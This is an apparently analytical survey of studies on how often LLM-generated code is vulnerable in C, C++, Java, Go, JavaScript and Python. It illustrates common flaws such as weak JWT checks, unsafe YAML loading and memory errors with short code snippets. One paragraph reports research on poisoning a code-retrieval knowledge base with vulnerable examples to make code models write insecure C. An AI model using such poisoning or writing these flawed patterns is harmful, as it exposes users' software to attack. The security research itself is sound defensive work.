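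Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, reused the 200 tasks with four different prompts and newer versions of four of the five models. Adding up their tables gives the following totals:

| Language | Programs | Programs with a finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4,000 | 244 | 6.1% |
| Java | 4,000 | 214 | 5.4% |
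| C++ | 4,000 | 166 | 4.2% |
| Python | 4,000 | 96 | 2.4% |

With the plain prompt, which is the closest match to the earlier study, SonarQube reported 59 vulnerabilities in Java and 48 in C++. In the earlier study, C++ had more than Java. The order reversed with the same tasks, the same analyser and only slightly newer models, so the difference between these two languages is probably too small to matter.

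C ranked last mostly because of the libraries and defaults the models used, rather than its lack of memory safety. With the plain prompt, C had 74 findings, each of which could have several labels. Of these, 46 were labelled as risky cryptography and 35 as poor certificate checks, while only 11 had the general label for buffer errors. Python had 21 findings, 15 of them labelled as risky cryptography, so cryptography accounts for more than half of the difference in findings between the two languages.

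The C programs may still have memory errors, because SonarQube can overlook buffer overflows. Tihanyi and colleagues, using a model checker, found most generated C programs vulnerable. SonarQube also marks "security hotspots", code that a person should review but that may be harmless. With the plain prompt, it marked 1,014 in C, 274 in Java, 193 in Python and 173 in C++, so counting hotspots would make C look far worse than the other three.

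Python does worst on another of Kharma and colleagues' measures, which divides the number of vulnerabilities by the lines of code in the vulnerable programs alone. With the plain prompt, Python has about 61 vulnerabilities per thousand lines and C has about 25, mainly because the vulnerable Python programs are short, averaging 20 lines.

### Models compared with human programmers

If an analyser catches a larger share of flaws in one language than in another, dividing the model's vulnerability rate by the human rate in each language can correct for the difference. Missed flaws lower both rates, so the division cancels the error as long as the analyser catches human and model flaws equally well within each language.

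*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* makes this comparison for 787,562 human-written functions from public GitHub repositories. The models wrote their own version of each function from its description and, in most cases, its signature. Semgrep then scanned both versions. OpenAI's model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java but gpt-oss-20B for C. The table shows the share of functions with a finding and, in brackets, the ratio of that share to the human one.

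| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% (1.4) | 8.0% (1.4) | 5.7% (1.0) |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% (2.7) | 19.6% (6.5) | 6.1% (2.0) |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% (1.1) | 9.1% (1.0) | 6.7% (0.8) |

The study's summary gives a range of 1.4 to 6.5 times the human rate for Python and Java, but that range leaves out Qwen in Python, which had about the same rate as the human programmers.

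The extra risk from using a model therefore depends on the language. In Java, where human code had the lowest rate of all, every model produced at least twice as many vulnerable functions as people did. In C, there was hardly any difference between the models and people. A company that moved from C to Java because people write Java more safely would have lost much of that benefit by using these models, and all of it by using DeepSeek-Coder.

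The extra findings in the models' Java code must come from what the models have learned to write, because the human programmers had the same language, compiler and run-time checks. In DeepSeek's Java code, 62% of the findings are sensitive information in log files or debugging code left in the program. Findings at Semgrep's two highest severity levels also appeared 1.6 times as often in Qwen's Java code as in the human code, and 10.9 times as often in DeepSeek's.

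In Python, comparing totals probably makes the models' code look safer than it is relative to human code. About half of the findings in the human code are failures to check for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates as informational. Code from OpenAI's model rarely had that finding, but it had six times as many findings as the human code for operating system command injection, where an attacker gets the program to run commands of their choice.

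The human-written C functions had more high-severity findings than any model's, largely because of buffer overflows, but this doesn't establish that models write safer C. The generated functions were about half as long, so they had less code that could contain mistakes. Also, 16% of Qwen's C answers were empty or couldn't be parsed, and nobody tested whether the rest did what the description asked.

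All three sets of models are old by now. A smaller test in the same study used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 200 tasks per language:

| Language | Human functions with a finding | Claude Opus 4.8 functions with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Python has the largest penalty here, at 1.8 times the human rate. The Java difference could be chance, and the C difference is borderline. These tasks are unusually hard because the researchers picked ones on which at least two of the older models had produced several findings of the same kind, so comparing the two tables can't show exactly how much the Java penalty has shrunk. But the change in the languages' ranking is what one would expect if the penalty comes from training rather than from the language.

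### Code in public repositories

In laboratory tasks, no developer decides which generated code to keep. Fu and colleagues instead examined snippets in GitHub projects that developers had attributed to Copilot, CodeWhisperer or Codeium. According to Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, that study found security weaknesses in nearly 30% of the Python snippets and 25% of the JavaScript snippets. This gap is small, and JavaScript had the higher rate in both Veracode's tests and the ten web scenarios.

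The sample includes only snippets that a developer had put into a project and credited to an AI assistant. Developers may be more likely to mention an assistant in a demonstration project than in a company's payment system. The Python and JavaScript projects may also serve different purposes. Any of these factors could explain a five-point difference.

Later repository studies have much larger samples but have trouble telling whether AI or a person wrote the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* describes one by Mao and colleagues that covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It uses a language model, among other methods, to guess which code is generated. If the detector recognises generated code more easily in one language, that changes the comparison between languages. There is also no human-written version of the same function to compare with the generated one. A separate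 study of AI-written commits found that a substantial fraction of the problems they introduced were never fixed, so some of this code stays in use for a long time.

The early figures are out of date. The 40% rate for Copilot dates from 2021, and Majdinasab and colleagues found a lower rate, about 27%, when they repeated the experiment in 2023. Fu and colleagues' snippets also come from the first generation of coding assistants. They show what people once accepted into their projects, but they can't be used to predict what a model released this year will write in Python or JavaScript.

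### The rankings side by side

The table adds the CodeQL results of Cicalese and colleagues. For studies with several models, the rates are averages.

| Study | Analyser | Highest to lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode | its own | Java 72%, C# 45%, JavaScript 43%, Python 38% |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | CodeQL, with a script for Go | JavaScript 87%, Java 76%, Python 68%, Go 49% |
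| Kharma and colleagues (four prompts) | SonarQube | C 6.1%, Java 5.4%, C++ 4.2%, Python 2.4% |
| *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* | Semgrep | Java 11.3%, C 8.4%, Python 7.3% |
| Cicalese and colleagues | CodeQL | Python 41.0%, Java 8.8%, C 0.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | CodeQL | Python 30%, JavaScript 25% |

The rates depend mostly on the tasks. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues chose ten situations where mistakes are likely, and counted every type of weakness in the resulting code. Many of Kharma and colleagues' tasks involve no network, database or password, so they offer far fewer chances to introduce a vulnerability. Neither rate is an estimate of how much generated code in everyday use is vulnerable.

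The ranking of the languages depends heavily on the analyser's rules. A rule about rate limits raises JavaScript's vulnerability rate, and a rule about untrusted data raises the rates for both JavaScript and Java. C can rank either worst or by far the best, although CWEval's exploit tests suggest that C's 0.8% rate in the table is low because the analyser missed flaws.

Java has a higher rate than Python in four of the five studies that include both, each using a different analyser. This evidence is weaker than it seems because almost the whole gap in the comparison with human code comes from DeepSeek-Coder, while the other two models had nearly the same rate in both languages. The fifth study, by Cicalese and colleagues, found the opposite order by a wide margin. Still, it seems more likely than not that models from 2023 to 2025 wrote less secure Java than Python on tasks like these.

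If so, memory safety isn't the cause, because both languages have it. The rates don't separate statically typed languages from dynamically typed ones either. Java and Go are both statically typed, but Java's rate in the ten web scenarios is 27 percentage points higher than Go's. Of the two dynamically typed languages, one has a higher rate than Java and the other has a lower one.

### Languages, models and prompts compared

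Switching models or improving the prompt is usually easier than changing a project's language. The table shows how much the average vulnerability rate changes with each of these three factors, averaging over the other two.

| Study | Between languages | Between models | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | 33 points (38% to 72%) | under 1 point between small, medium and large models | one prompt |
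| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | 39 points (49% to 87%) | 12 points (64% to 77%) | large, but measured differently |
| Kharma and colleagues (four prompts) | 3.7 points (2.4% to 6.1%) | 2.1 points (3.6% to 5.7%) | 1.1 points (4.0% to 5.1%) |
| *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* | 4.0 points (7.3% to 11.3%) | 6.0 points (6.2% to 12.2%) | one prompt |

In three of the four studies, the language appears to matter more than the model. Two models writing Java face the same tasks and the same analyser rules, so the gap between them comes mostly from their code. But Java and Go are checked with different rules, which also affects the gap between the languages, so the true effect of the language could be much smaller than 39 points.

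The exception is the comparison with human code, where one model, DeepSeek-Coder, strongly affects both columns. Without it, the gap between languages shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.2, and the gap between the remaining two models is 2.3. Veracode's figure for models is an average over size classes, which can hide large differences between models of the same size.

The best model also depends on the language. In the ten web scenarios, o4-mini had the lowest vulnerability rate of the five models in Python, at 52%, but its rate in JavaScript was 89%, within one percentage point of the highest.

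The evidence on prompts conflicts. Kharma and colleagues compared a plain task description with a request for secure code, a request to reason step by step about security, and that same step-by-step request with a list of weaknesses relevant to the task. No prompt made a statistically significant difference. They tested each model and language separately, with around ten vulnerable programs per prompt, so they could have detected only a large effect. But there is little reason to expect that they missed a benefit, since the plain prompt had the fewest vulnerable programs overall, 161 of 4,000, and the prompt with the list had the most, 203. The programs written with the list were also longer, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

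Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found that prompts helped a good deal. Showing the model an insecure version and telling it not to write similar code reduced findings by only 12% on average. A checklist of security requirements reduced them by 36%, and letting the model write its own security prompt first reduced them by 46%. (They present these as reductions in the number of programs with a weakness, but they probably count something else. One prompt led to a 26% increase for o4-mini in JavaScript, and 26% more than 89% of programs would be more than all of them.)

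The two results are compatible. The checklist includes several of the weaknesses that the ten scenarios were built around, and most programs had a finding to begin with. Kharma and colleagues' models started at 4% with the plain prompt, on tasks where security advice often did not apply.

Prompts also changed the gap between languages. The checklist reduced findings by 60% in Python and 50% in Go, but by only 24% in JavaScript and 10% in Java. Fine-tuning, or further training on secure examples, reduced findings more in every language, from 41% in Java to 87% in Go. The fine-tuning figures are inflated, however, because the training examples were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios used in the test.

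Part of Java's resistance may come from how CodeQL counts findings. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report that fixes often introduced new findings about unchecked input, frequently in the code the model had added to validate or clean that input. CodeQL can therefore report one more finding for a Java program that adds a function to check a visitor's text than for the version that doesn't check it.

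## The same weakness written in five languages

An overall vulnerability rate for a language combines many kinds of mistake, so it can't show whether a model makes one particular mistake more often in Go than in Python. Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval's exploit tests to compare one weakness at a time across C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They tested 380,800 programs written by 32 models from Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The models date from February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to August 2026 (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are conditional vulnerability rates, meaning the share of working programs that fail the security test.

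C had the highest vulnerability rate of the five languages in 27 of the 32 models. On average, Go and C++ came next, followed by JavaScript and Python. This ranking leaves out C's eleven memory-safety tasks, so extra tasks about buffer overflows don't explain C's high rate. The mix of tasks doesn't explain it either, since C also had the highest rate on the 15 weaknesses tested in all five languages.

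Go's position is more surprising because it did worse here than JavaScript and Python, but had the lowest rate of four languages in the ten web scenarios that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues scanned with CodeQL. The results for individual weaknesses show how a language can do well on one set of tasks and badly on another.

### Checking a signature

After a user logs in, a web application often gives them a signed token and checks the signature on every later request. In the JSON Web Token format, the token's header names the algorithm that signed it. But the sender controls the header, so a program that trusts the header lets an attacker choose the algorithm. *How to Handle JWTs in Python*, a discussion on the login company Auth0's forum, describes the best-known attack, in which the attacker changes the algorithm to "none" and some libraries then accept the token without checking any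 signature.

The program should therefore specify the algorithm itself. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the C programs failed the test for this weakness (CWE-347), but only 4% of the Python programs did. Nearly all the Python programs contain a call like this one:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

The Python library raises an error if the last argument is missing. In Go, the equivalent call works without it:

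```go
jwt.Parse(token, func(t *jwt.Token) (any, error) {
    return key, nil
})
```

To accept only tokens signed with the HS256 algorithm, the programmer has to add the option `jwt.WithValidMethods([]string{"HS256"})`. The documentation of jwt-go (2026), a library that more than 18,000 Go packages import, strongly encourages this, but several of its examples leave the option out.

Python's advantage here comes from a fairly recent version of a library rather than from the language itself. PyJWT's changelog lists the required argument among the changes from the older 1.x versions. When Parga (2021) posted the resulting error message to a forum in *jwt decode() errror*, one reply suggested going back from version 2.0 to 1.7.

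A program can supply the required argument and still be insecure. The Auth0 discussion is about example code that reads the algorithm from the token's header and passes it to `algorithms`. PyJWT accepts this, which lets the attacker choose the algorithm again.

The gap between 73% and 4% also exaggerates the practical danger. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the insecure C, Go and JavaScript programs check the signature with the key but accept any HMAC algorithm. These algorithms sign with a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can't produce a valid signature with any of them. The programs are still worth fixing, because they break a rule in RFC 8725, the token standard's official guidance, that each key should work with exactly one algorithm.

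A static analyser might have missed this difference. CodeQL's *Missing JWT signature check* flags Go programs that read a token without verifying its signature, but these programs do verify it.

### Loading YAML and evaluating expressions

Deserialization turns stored text back into a program's objects. In the Python and JavaScript tasks on unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), the text is YAML, a common format for configuration files. The Python library PyYAML has a powerful loader that can create almost any Python object, which lets a malicious file run commands on the machine. CWEval's prompt imports this loader, and most Python programs used it:

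```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # unsafe
yaml.safe_load(text)             # safe
```

In the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected by hand, every Python program that passed the imported loader to `yaml.load` was insecure. About one program in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. Over all 32 models, 80% of the working Python programs failed. None of the JavaScript programs did, because their YAML loader is safe by default:

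```javascript
yaml.load(text)                  // safe
```

The 80% figure is weak evidence about Python as a language, since the secure and insecure programs differ by one function call. The prompt alone doesn't explain it either, because the results varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same prompts in 2024 and all its working programs were secure, while the newest DeepSeek models wrote insecure programs almost every time.

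The order reverses for programs that evaluate an expression from a user (CWE-95), such as `2 * (3 + 4)`. In both languages, `eval(expression)` gives the right answer but also runs any other code the user types. Python's standard library has an alternative:

```python
tree = ast.parse(expression, mode="eval")
```

Python's standard library can turn the text into a syntax tree without running it, and the program can then calculate only the operations it allows. Most Python programs took this approach. JavaScript has no expression parser in its standard library, and most of its programs used `eval` or the similar `new Function`. These results therefore don't show that either language is safer in general for processing untrusted text.

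### Extracting archives and escaping text

An archive can contain a file named `../../settings.txt`. If a program appends this name to the destination folder's path without checking it, the file ends up two levels above that folder, where it may overwrite something important. This is a form of path traversal (CWE-22). Go had a clearly lower rate of path traversal than the other languages.

The C and C++ programs reproduced an extraction example that has no path check. The Python programs called `extractall`, which unpacks a whole archive at once, without the filter that would reject dangerous paths. The Go programs had neither an example to copy nor a single function that does the job. Most of them extracted the files one at a time and included a check along these lines:

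```go
target := filepath.Join(folder, entry.Name)
if !strings.HasPrefix(target, folder+"/") {
    return errors.New("file outside the folder")
}
```

So on this task, the languages with a convenient solution got the less secure programs.

For cross-site scripting (CWE-79), C suffers from the lack of a ready-made function. A program that inserts a username into a web page has to escape it, which means replacing characters such as `<` so that the browser displays them as text. Python and Go can do this in one call:

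```python
message += html.escape(username)
```

```go
message += html.EscapeString(username)
```

C's standard library has no such function. The model would have to write its own, including the code that makes room for the longer text, and the insecure programs simply skip this step:

```c
strcat(message, username);
```

The difference between languages was large for Google's smaller Flash models. Their rates of cross-site scripting were close to zero in Go and Python, but every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for this weakness was insecure.

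Path traversal and cross-site scripting are the main reasons C has fallen further behind. In four of the seven model families (Google, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax), C improved the least of the five languages between their first and newest models.

In OpenAI's models, by contrast, C improved the most, and the newest models have the smallest differences between languages of any family. OpenAI's flagship also had a cross-site scripting rate of zero across all languages combined, so its working C programs must have escaped the text. C's lack of an escaping function is an obstacle, but a model can learn to write one.

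C++ had the lowest rate of another kind of injection, in which an attacker changes a query for data in an XML document (CWE-643). Almost all the insecure programs built the query from the user's text, which most of the C++ programs avoided doing.

### Log entries and HTTP headers

For two weaknesses, the language made almost no difference because nearly every program was insecure. The first is log injection (CWE-117). The models typically wrote the user's message into the log unchanged:

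```python
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If the message contains a line break, an attacker can use it to add a false entry. Here one message has produced both lines:

```
[10:02] Received: hello
[10:03] Received: payment approved
```

HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) uses the same trick on the headers that a web server sends before a page. A line break in one header lets the attacker write the headers after it, and the page too. Santos de Moura and colleagues found programs that carefully checked the header's type and then used its value without removing line breaks.

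These failures probably occur because models rarely treat a line break as dangerous unless the prompt mentions it, whatever the language. They don't come from the lack of a convenient function, since removing the line breaks takes a single call in Python. Models can also write the secure version, as GPT-5 did in more than half of its working programs for HTTP response splitting, although OpenAI's newest models have lost part of that gain.

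### Do models take the shortest path?

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models produce the most direct solution that the language or the prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. The YAML loaders, the token libraries and the unescaped C text fit this conclusion well.

But taken literally, the explanation conflicts with several of their own results. `eval(expression)` is equally short in Python and JavaScript, yet most Python programs use the longer and safer syntax tree. The Go programs include a path check, though they would be shorter without it. And in tasks about exhausting a computer's resources (CWE-400), the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek have become less secure by doing more than necessary. Earlier models searched for the user's exact text, while the newer ones treat it as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can write so that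 it takes an extremely long time to run.

A looser version fits better: models write code in the way that seems normal given their training data, the library and the prompt. But this version is harder to disprove, because almost any result can seem normal afterwards.

The table shows where the differences seem to come from.

| Task | What differs | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a token | only the Python library requires an algorithm | library |
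| Loading YAML | unsafe loader in Python, safe default in JavaScript | prompt and library |
| Evaluating an expression | only Python has a built-in parser | standard library |
| Extracting an archive | no ready-made solution in Go | library and available examples |
| Escaping text | no ready-made function in C | standard library, and partly the language |

Static types, the compiler and run-time checks don't directly explain any of these differences, except partly in C, where manual memory management makes an escaping function more work to write. In practice, a standard library is hard to separate from its language, since everyone who chooses Python gets its expression parser. But a project can add an escaping function in C, or forbid the unsafe loader in Python, without switching languages.

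A proper test would change one of these things at a time, for example by removing the unsafe import from the Python prompt or giving the C prompt an escaping function. Santos de Moura and colleagues kept CWEval's prompts as they were, so their results can't show how much of the 80% for YAML is due to the import.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports the closest experiment. It tested systems that search a collection of existing code for similar examples and add them to the prompt, after vulnerable code had been planted in the collection. Examples that closely resembled the task raised the vulnerability rate of the generated C code, but the rates for Java and Python stayed stable. The paper attributes this stability to safety mechanisms built into the two languages. The YAML results give reason to doubt that explanation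 for Python, because an unsafe loader in the prompt usually ended up in the program and nothing in the language prevented it.

Human code offers some indirect evidence. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the same few weakness types dominate the findings within each language, whether people or models wrote the code, but the number of findings varies up to tenfold. We would expect this if a language and its libraries largely determine which mistakes are easy to make, while the programmer or model determines how often they happen. The study recommends assessing generated code separately for each language instead of using one risk model for all.

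### A study that found similar trends in every language

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten programs per task, and tracked the gap between the share of tasks a model can solve and the share it can solve securely. The gap narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude, to 10 and 17.7 percentage points in their newest versions, but not for Llama, whose newest version had a gap of 25.2 points.

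They then checked whether a single language, such as C, caused the gap. Security lagged behind functionality in all five languages, and they concluded that the programming language is "not a primary discriminator of the observed trends". Santos de Moura and colleagues present their results as showing the opposite.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the conclusion is about trends. If the gap fell from 30 to 20 points in C and from 20 to 10 points in Python, for example, the trend would be the same in both languages, but C would be worse throughout.

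Averaging over all weaknesses can also hide large differences between languages, because they partly cancel out. Python did much better than Go at checking tokens but worse at extracting archives.

The scoring hides more. Cannavale and colleagues mainly report results for *k* = 10, and they generated exactly ten programs per task. A task therefore gets full marks for security if even one of the ten programs is both working and secure. Suppose a model writes ten working Python programs for a YAML task and two of them use the safe loader:

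```
conditional vulnerability rate = (10 − 2) / 10 = 80%
func-sec@10                    = 1 − C(8, 10) / C(10, 10) = 1 − 0 = 100%
```

Python does as well as JavaScript by the second measure. Cannavale and colleagues also checked their results for *k* = 1, which avoids this problem but still averages over weaknesses.

Some of their results by language differ from the usual order. Llama 4 had a narrower gap in C than in Python, and GPT-5.2 did best in C++. The memory-safety tasks may be part of the reason, because models in the larger study did better on those eleven tasks than on the 20 other C tasks, so including them would make C look safer. For example, if the gap were 40 points on the 20 tasks and 5 points on the eleven, C's average gap would be about 28 points instead of 40.

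In the larger study, C improved less than the other languages in four model families, and that difference may be real. But Cannavale and colleagues tested none of those four. The only family in both studies is OpenAI's, where the gap between languages has narrowed.

Claude and Llama, which were outside the larger study, also wrote insecure code in nearly every program for log injection and HTTP response splitting. For unsafe deserialization, however, Cannavale and colleagues report a rate of 0% for eleven of their twelve models and 53% for the other, GPT-5.2. They used the same prompts, so this is more evidence that an unsafe import doesn't force a model to write insecure code. Their chart calls for some caution because it shows a rate of 0% for GPT-5.2 on path traversal, but the rate in the text is 18%.

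Whichever of the five languages someone chooses, a newer model is likely to write more secure code than an old one, but the mistakes that remain depend on the language and the libraries. Both studies are compatible with this.

### Too few tasks for exact rates

The benchmark is small. Not counting the memory-safety tasks, Peng and colleagues report 25 tasks in Python, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++, 20 in C and 19 in Go. Go's 19 tasks cover at least the 15 shared weaknesses, so at least 11 of those weaknesses have only one Go task. If the YAML prompt had imported the safe loader, or the C prompt had come with a different archive example, some of the largest differences between languages could have disappeared.

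There is less evidence for the explanations than for the rates. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in programs from only the first and newest flagship models in each family. The rates pool models released over two and a half years, so they don't estimate how often a current model makes these mistakes.

The security tests also run each function on its own. In a complete application, a web framework might reject a header containing a line break, or a team might have its own escaping function that the model could call. These protections would only help if the model used them. A larger codebase could also give the model more examples of insecure code to copy.

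CWEval has no Rust tasks, and a Rust version would need the same care with libraries as the versions in other languages. If Rust's token library required the caller to specify an algorithm and Go's did not, Rust would look safer for a reason unrelated to the borrow checker.

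## Memory errors in generated C and C++

The ranking of C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python left out the errors C is best known for, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after freeing it. If models make these errors often in C, switching to a memory-safe language would prevent many vulnerabilities, whatever its libraries are like.

### How a model comes to write a memory error

A language model continues a program in whatever way its training data makes likely, and public C code contains many unsafe calls. The same line of C can also be safe in one program and dangerous in another. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of `snprintf`, which writes no more than a stated number of characters but is still dangerous if the program has already freed the buffer. *CNnotator* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that C source code shows only implicitly how a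 program manages memory. For example, the declaration `char *str` doesn't state how large the block of memory it points to is, which part of the program should free it, or whether it is still valid.

In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, students wrote a shopping-list program in C, half of them with suggestions from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One function had to write an item's details into a buffer that the caller supplies. Codex suggested something like this:

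```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

`sprintf` writes the whole text, even if the buffer is too small. The file sets a limit of 100 characters near the top, but this function doesn't use it, so an item with a 200-letter name overwrites at least 100 bytes of other data. Calling `snprintf` with the limit would fix this. The unsafe version still passed the basic functional tests. A C compiler accepts it because `str` has the right type, and usually gives no warning because the function doesn't specify the buffer's size.

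The use-after-free error in the same experiment comes from a single assignment. A new list entry has to store the item's name, and there are two ways to write this:

```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;           // copies the address
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);   // copies the text
```

With the first version, the list and the caller share one block of memory. The error appears when the caller frees it:

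```c
char *name = read_name();
list_add_item_at_pos(&list, name, 2.50, 1, 1);
free(name);
list_print(list);    // reads freed memory
```

The compiler accepts this too. GCC can warn about simple cases in which a function frees a block and then uses it, but here the assignment and the call to `free` are in different functions, often in files that the compiler processes separately. In C++, a field of type `std::string` copies the text by default, so a model that uses the standard library avoids this error.

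Of the 29 students with the assistant, 24 had the address-copying version in their final program. In 17 of those 24, Codex suggested it first. In five of the other seven, the student wrote it first and Codex then suggested it again, which fits the tendency of models to repeat mistakes in the code they continue.

An integer overflow can lead to a memory error by making an allocation too small. This invented function loads an image with four bytes per pixel, using a width and height from the file:

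```c
uint32_t bytes = width * height * 4;
unsigned char *pixels = malloc(bytes);
for (uint32_t y = 0; y < height; y++)
    read_row(file, pixels + (size_t)y * width * 4, width);
```

Suppose that all the sizes are 32-bit unsigned numbers, which wrap round to zero at 4,294,967,296. An attacker's file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385:

```
65,536 × 16,385 × 4            = 4,295,229,440
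4,295,229,440 − 4,294,967,296  =       262,144
```

The program allocates 262,144 bytes, enough for exactly one row, and then writes 16,384 more rows past the end. The compiler accepts the multiplication because C defines wrapping for unsigned numbers, and the undefined behaviour begins only when the program writes the second row. In Java, the same multiplication would also wrap to 262,144, but writing the second row would throw an exception. To prevent the error in C, the program has to check that the product fits before calculating it.

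### What formal verification found in C

The largest body of evidence on generated C comes from Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*. They asked nine models for small programs with prompts that combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "relaxed". They kept 331,000 programs that GCC could compile, removed near-duplicates, and checked the remaining 310,531 with ESBMC, a bounded model checker. Its central formula has this form:

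```
start(s0)  AND  step(s0, s1)  AND ... AND  step(sk−1, sk)
           AND  (unsafe(s1) OR ... OR unsafe(sk))
```

Each `s` is a state of the program, meaning its position in the code and the values of all its variables. The formula is true if the program can start in `s0`, run for `k` steps, and break a safety rule on the way. A solver looks for values that make it true. For a program that adds two integers, it might find 2,147,483,647 and 1, whose sum doesn't fit in a 32-bit signed integer. ESBMC searched each program to increasing depths for up to 500 seconds.

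The verifier found a violation in 62.07% of the programs. It proved 8.27% free of the errors it checks for, ran out of time on 26.99%, and failed with an error on the rest. Some of the undecided programs probably contain violations too, so 62.07% is a minimum. The violation rate by model ranged from 51% for Llama 2 13B to 67% for Gemma 7B.

These figures are high partly because ESBMC counts any broken rule as a vulnerability, whether or not an attacker could make use of it. The vulnerable programs had 765,366 violations, about four each:

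| Type of violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Following a null pointer | 37.8% |
| "Buffer overflow on scanf" | 28.0% |
| Following another invalid pointer | 9.7% |
| Array index out of bounds | 8.7% |
| Arithmetic overflow | 8.7% |
| Memory never freed | 2.8% |
| Using freed or expired memory | 0.6% |
| Other | 3.8% |

Null pointers make up the largest group. In C, `malloc` returns a null pointer when no memory is left, and many programs never check for this. Dereferencing a null pointer usually crashes the program but seldom lets an attacker take control. About a quarter of the arithmetic overflows involve floating-point numbers. These overflows usually produce the value "infinity" and leave memory intact.

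The `scanf` category is even harder to interpret. The call `scanf("%s", name)` reads text of any length into a buffer and is as dangerous as the `sprintf` call above. But in Tihanyi and colleagues' opening example, a GPT-4 program reads two numbers and adds them, and ESBMC reports a buffer overflow for each number. The call `scanf("%d", &number1)` stores one integer in a variable of the right size, so it can't write past the end of it. The published totals don't separate this harmless case from the dangerous one.

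Tihanyi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a secure version of the program, but it only added a check that the user had typed a number. When they asked it specifically to prevent integer overflow, it added a test that they present as a failure. But the condition shown in their paper is the standard overflow check, and it works if it runs before the addition.

Many of the programs are small demonstrations that one person runs on their own computer, so they have no attacker. The same errors would be more serious in a network service. The 62% is good evidence that these models failed to check allocations, input lengths and numeric limits, but it doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit 62% of the programs.

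### Memory errors when the programs run

In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated C++ programs have errors while running. They gave 851 programming-contest tasks to three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) and collected human solutions to the same tasks. They compiled the programs with sanitizers, which add checks that report invalid memory accesses and undefined operations as they happen.

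The sanitizers reported errors in 15.5% of the generated programs and 4.3% of the human-written ones, counting only programs that could be run on at least one test. Among all programs that compiled, the rates were 9.3% and 2.6%. Heap buffer overflows were about ten times as frequent in the generated code, and signed integer overflows about eight times as frequent, but the human-written programs had more out-of-bounds reads.

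The comparison somewhat favors the human solutions, because contest judges had already accepted all of them, while the generated programs were unselected attempts. After adjusting for program length and the share of tests passed, Mahmud and colleagues still found that the odds of an error were 2.15 times as high for generated code. The tests used ordinary contest inputs, so an attacker who could choose the input might trigger errors in more of both the human and generated programs.

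Mahmud and colleagues also ran ESBMC on the same programs, and this time the human programs had the higher rate. Where ESBMC reached a verdict, it reported a violation in 60% of the human programs and 57% of the generated ones. Contest rules limit the size of the inputs, but ESBMC also checks inputs that the rules exclude. It can therefore report violations in around 60% of programs even when people wrote them and judges accepted them, which is another reason not to treat Tihanyi and colleagues' figure as a rate of exploitable programs.

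### Static analysis and the early studies

*LLM-CSEC* ran static analysers on code from ten models, most of them small and all now old. Each of its 84 prompts describes a situation that could lead to a known C or C++ weakness. With a plain system prompt, the share of files that CodeQL flagged ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 34% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The most common finding by far was an unchecked return value, such as when a program doesn't check whether it read the input successfully. This can lead to a memory error but isn't one itself. Buffer overflows were also common, with 59 findings across the ten models. When the system prompt described the assistant as good at writing secure code, unchecked return values fell from 241 to 181, but buffer overflows rose to 68. CodeGemma's alone rose from 7 to 15. A general request for security evidently doesn't make these models track buffer sizes.

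The early 40% vulnerability rate for GitHub Copilot comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in which Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 scenarios in 2021 and collected 1,689 programs. The scenarios covered Python and the hardware language Verilog as well as C, so the rate isn't for C alone. The study didn't compare Copilot with human programmers.

Sandoval and colleagues added that comparison a year later. They randomly assigned 58 students to write the shopping list with or without Codex and gave them two weeks. Three of the researchers then read the code together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and recorded the security bugs. Code written with Codex had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for code written without it.

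The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line of code was at most 10% above the other group's. The evidence for this was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold for those that also passed the unit tests (p = 0.06). Professional programmers might have caught more of the bad suggestions, or accepted more of them to save time.

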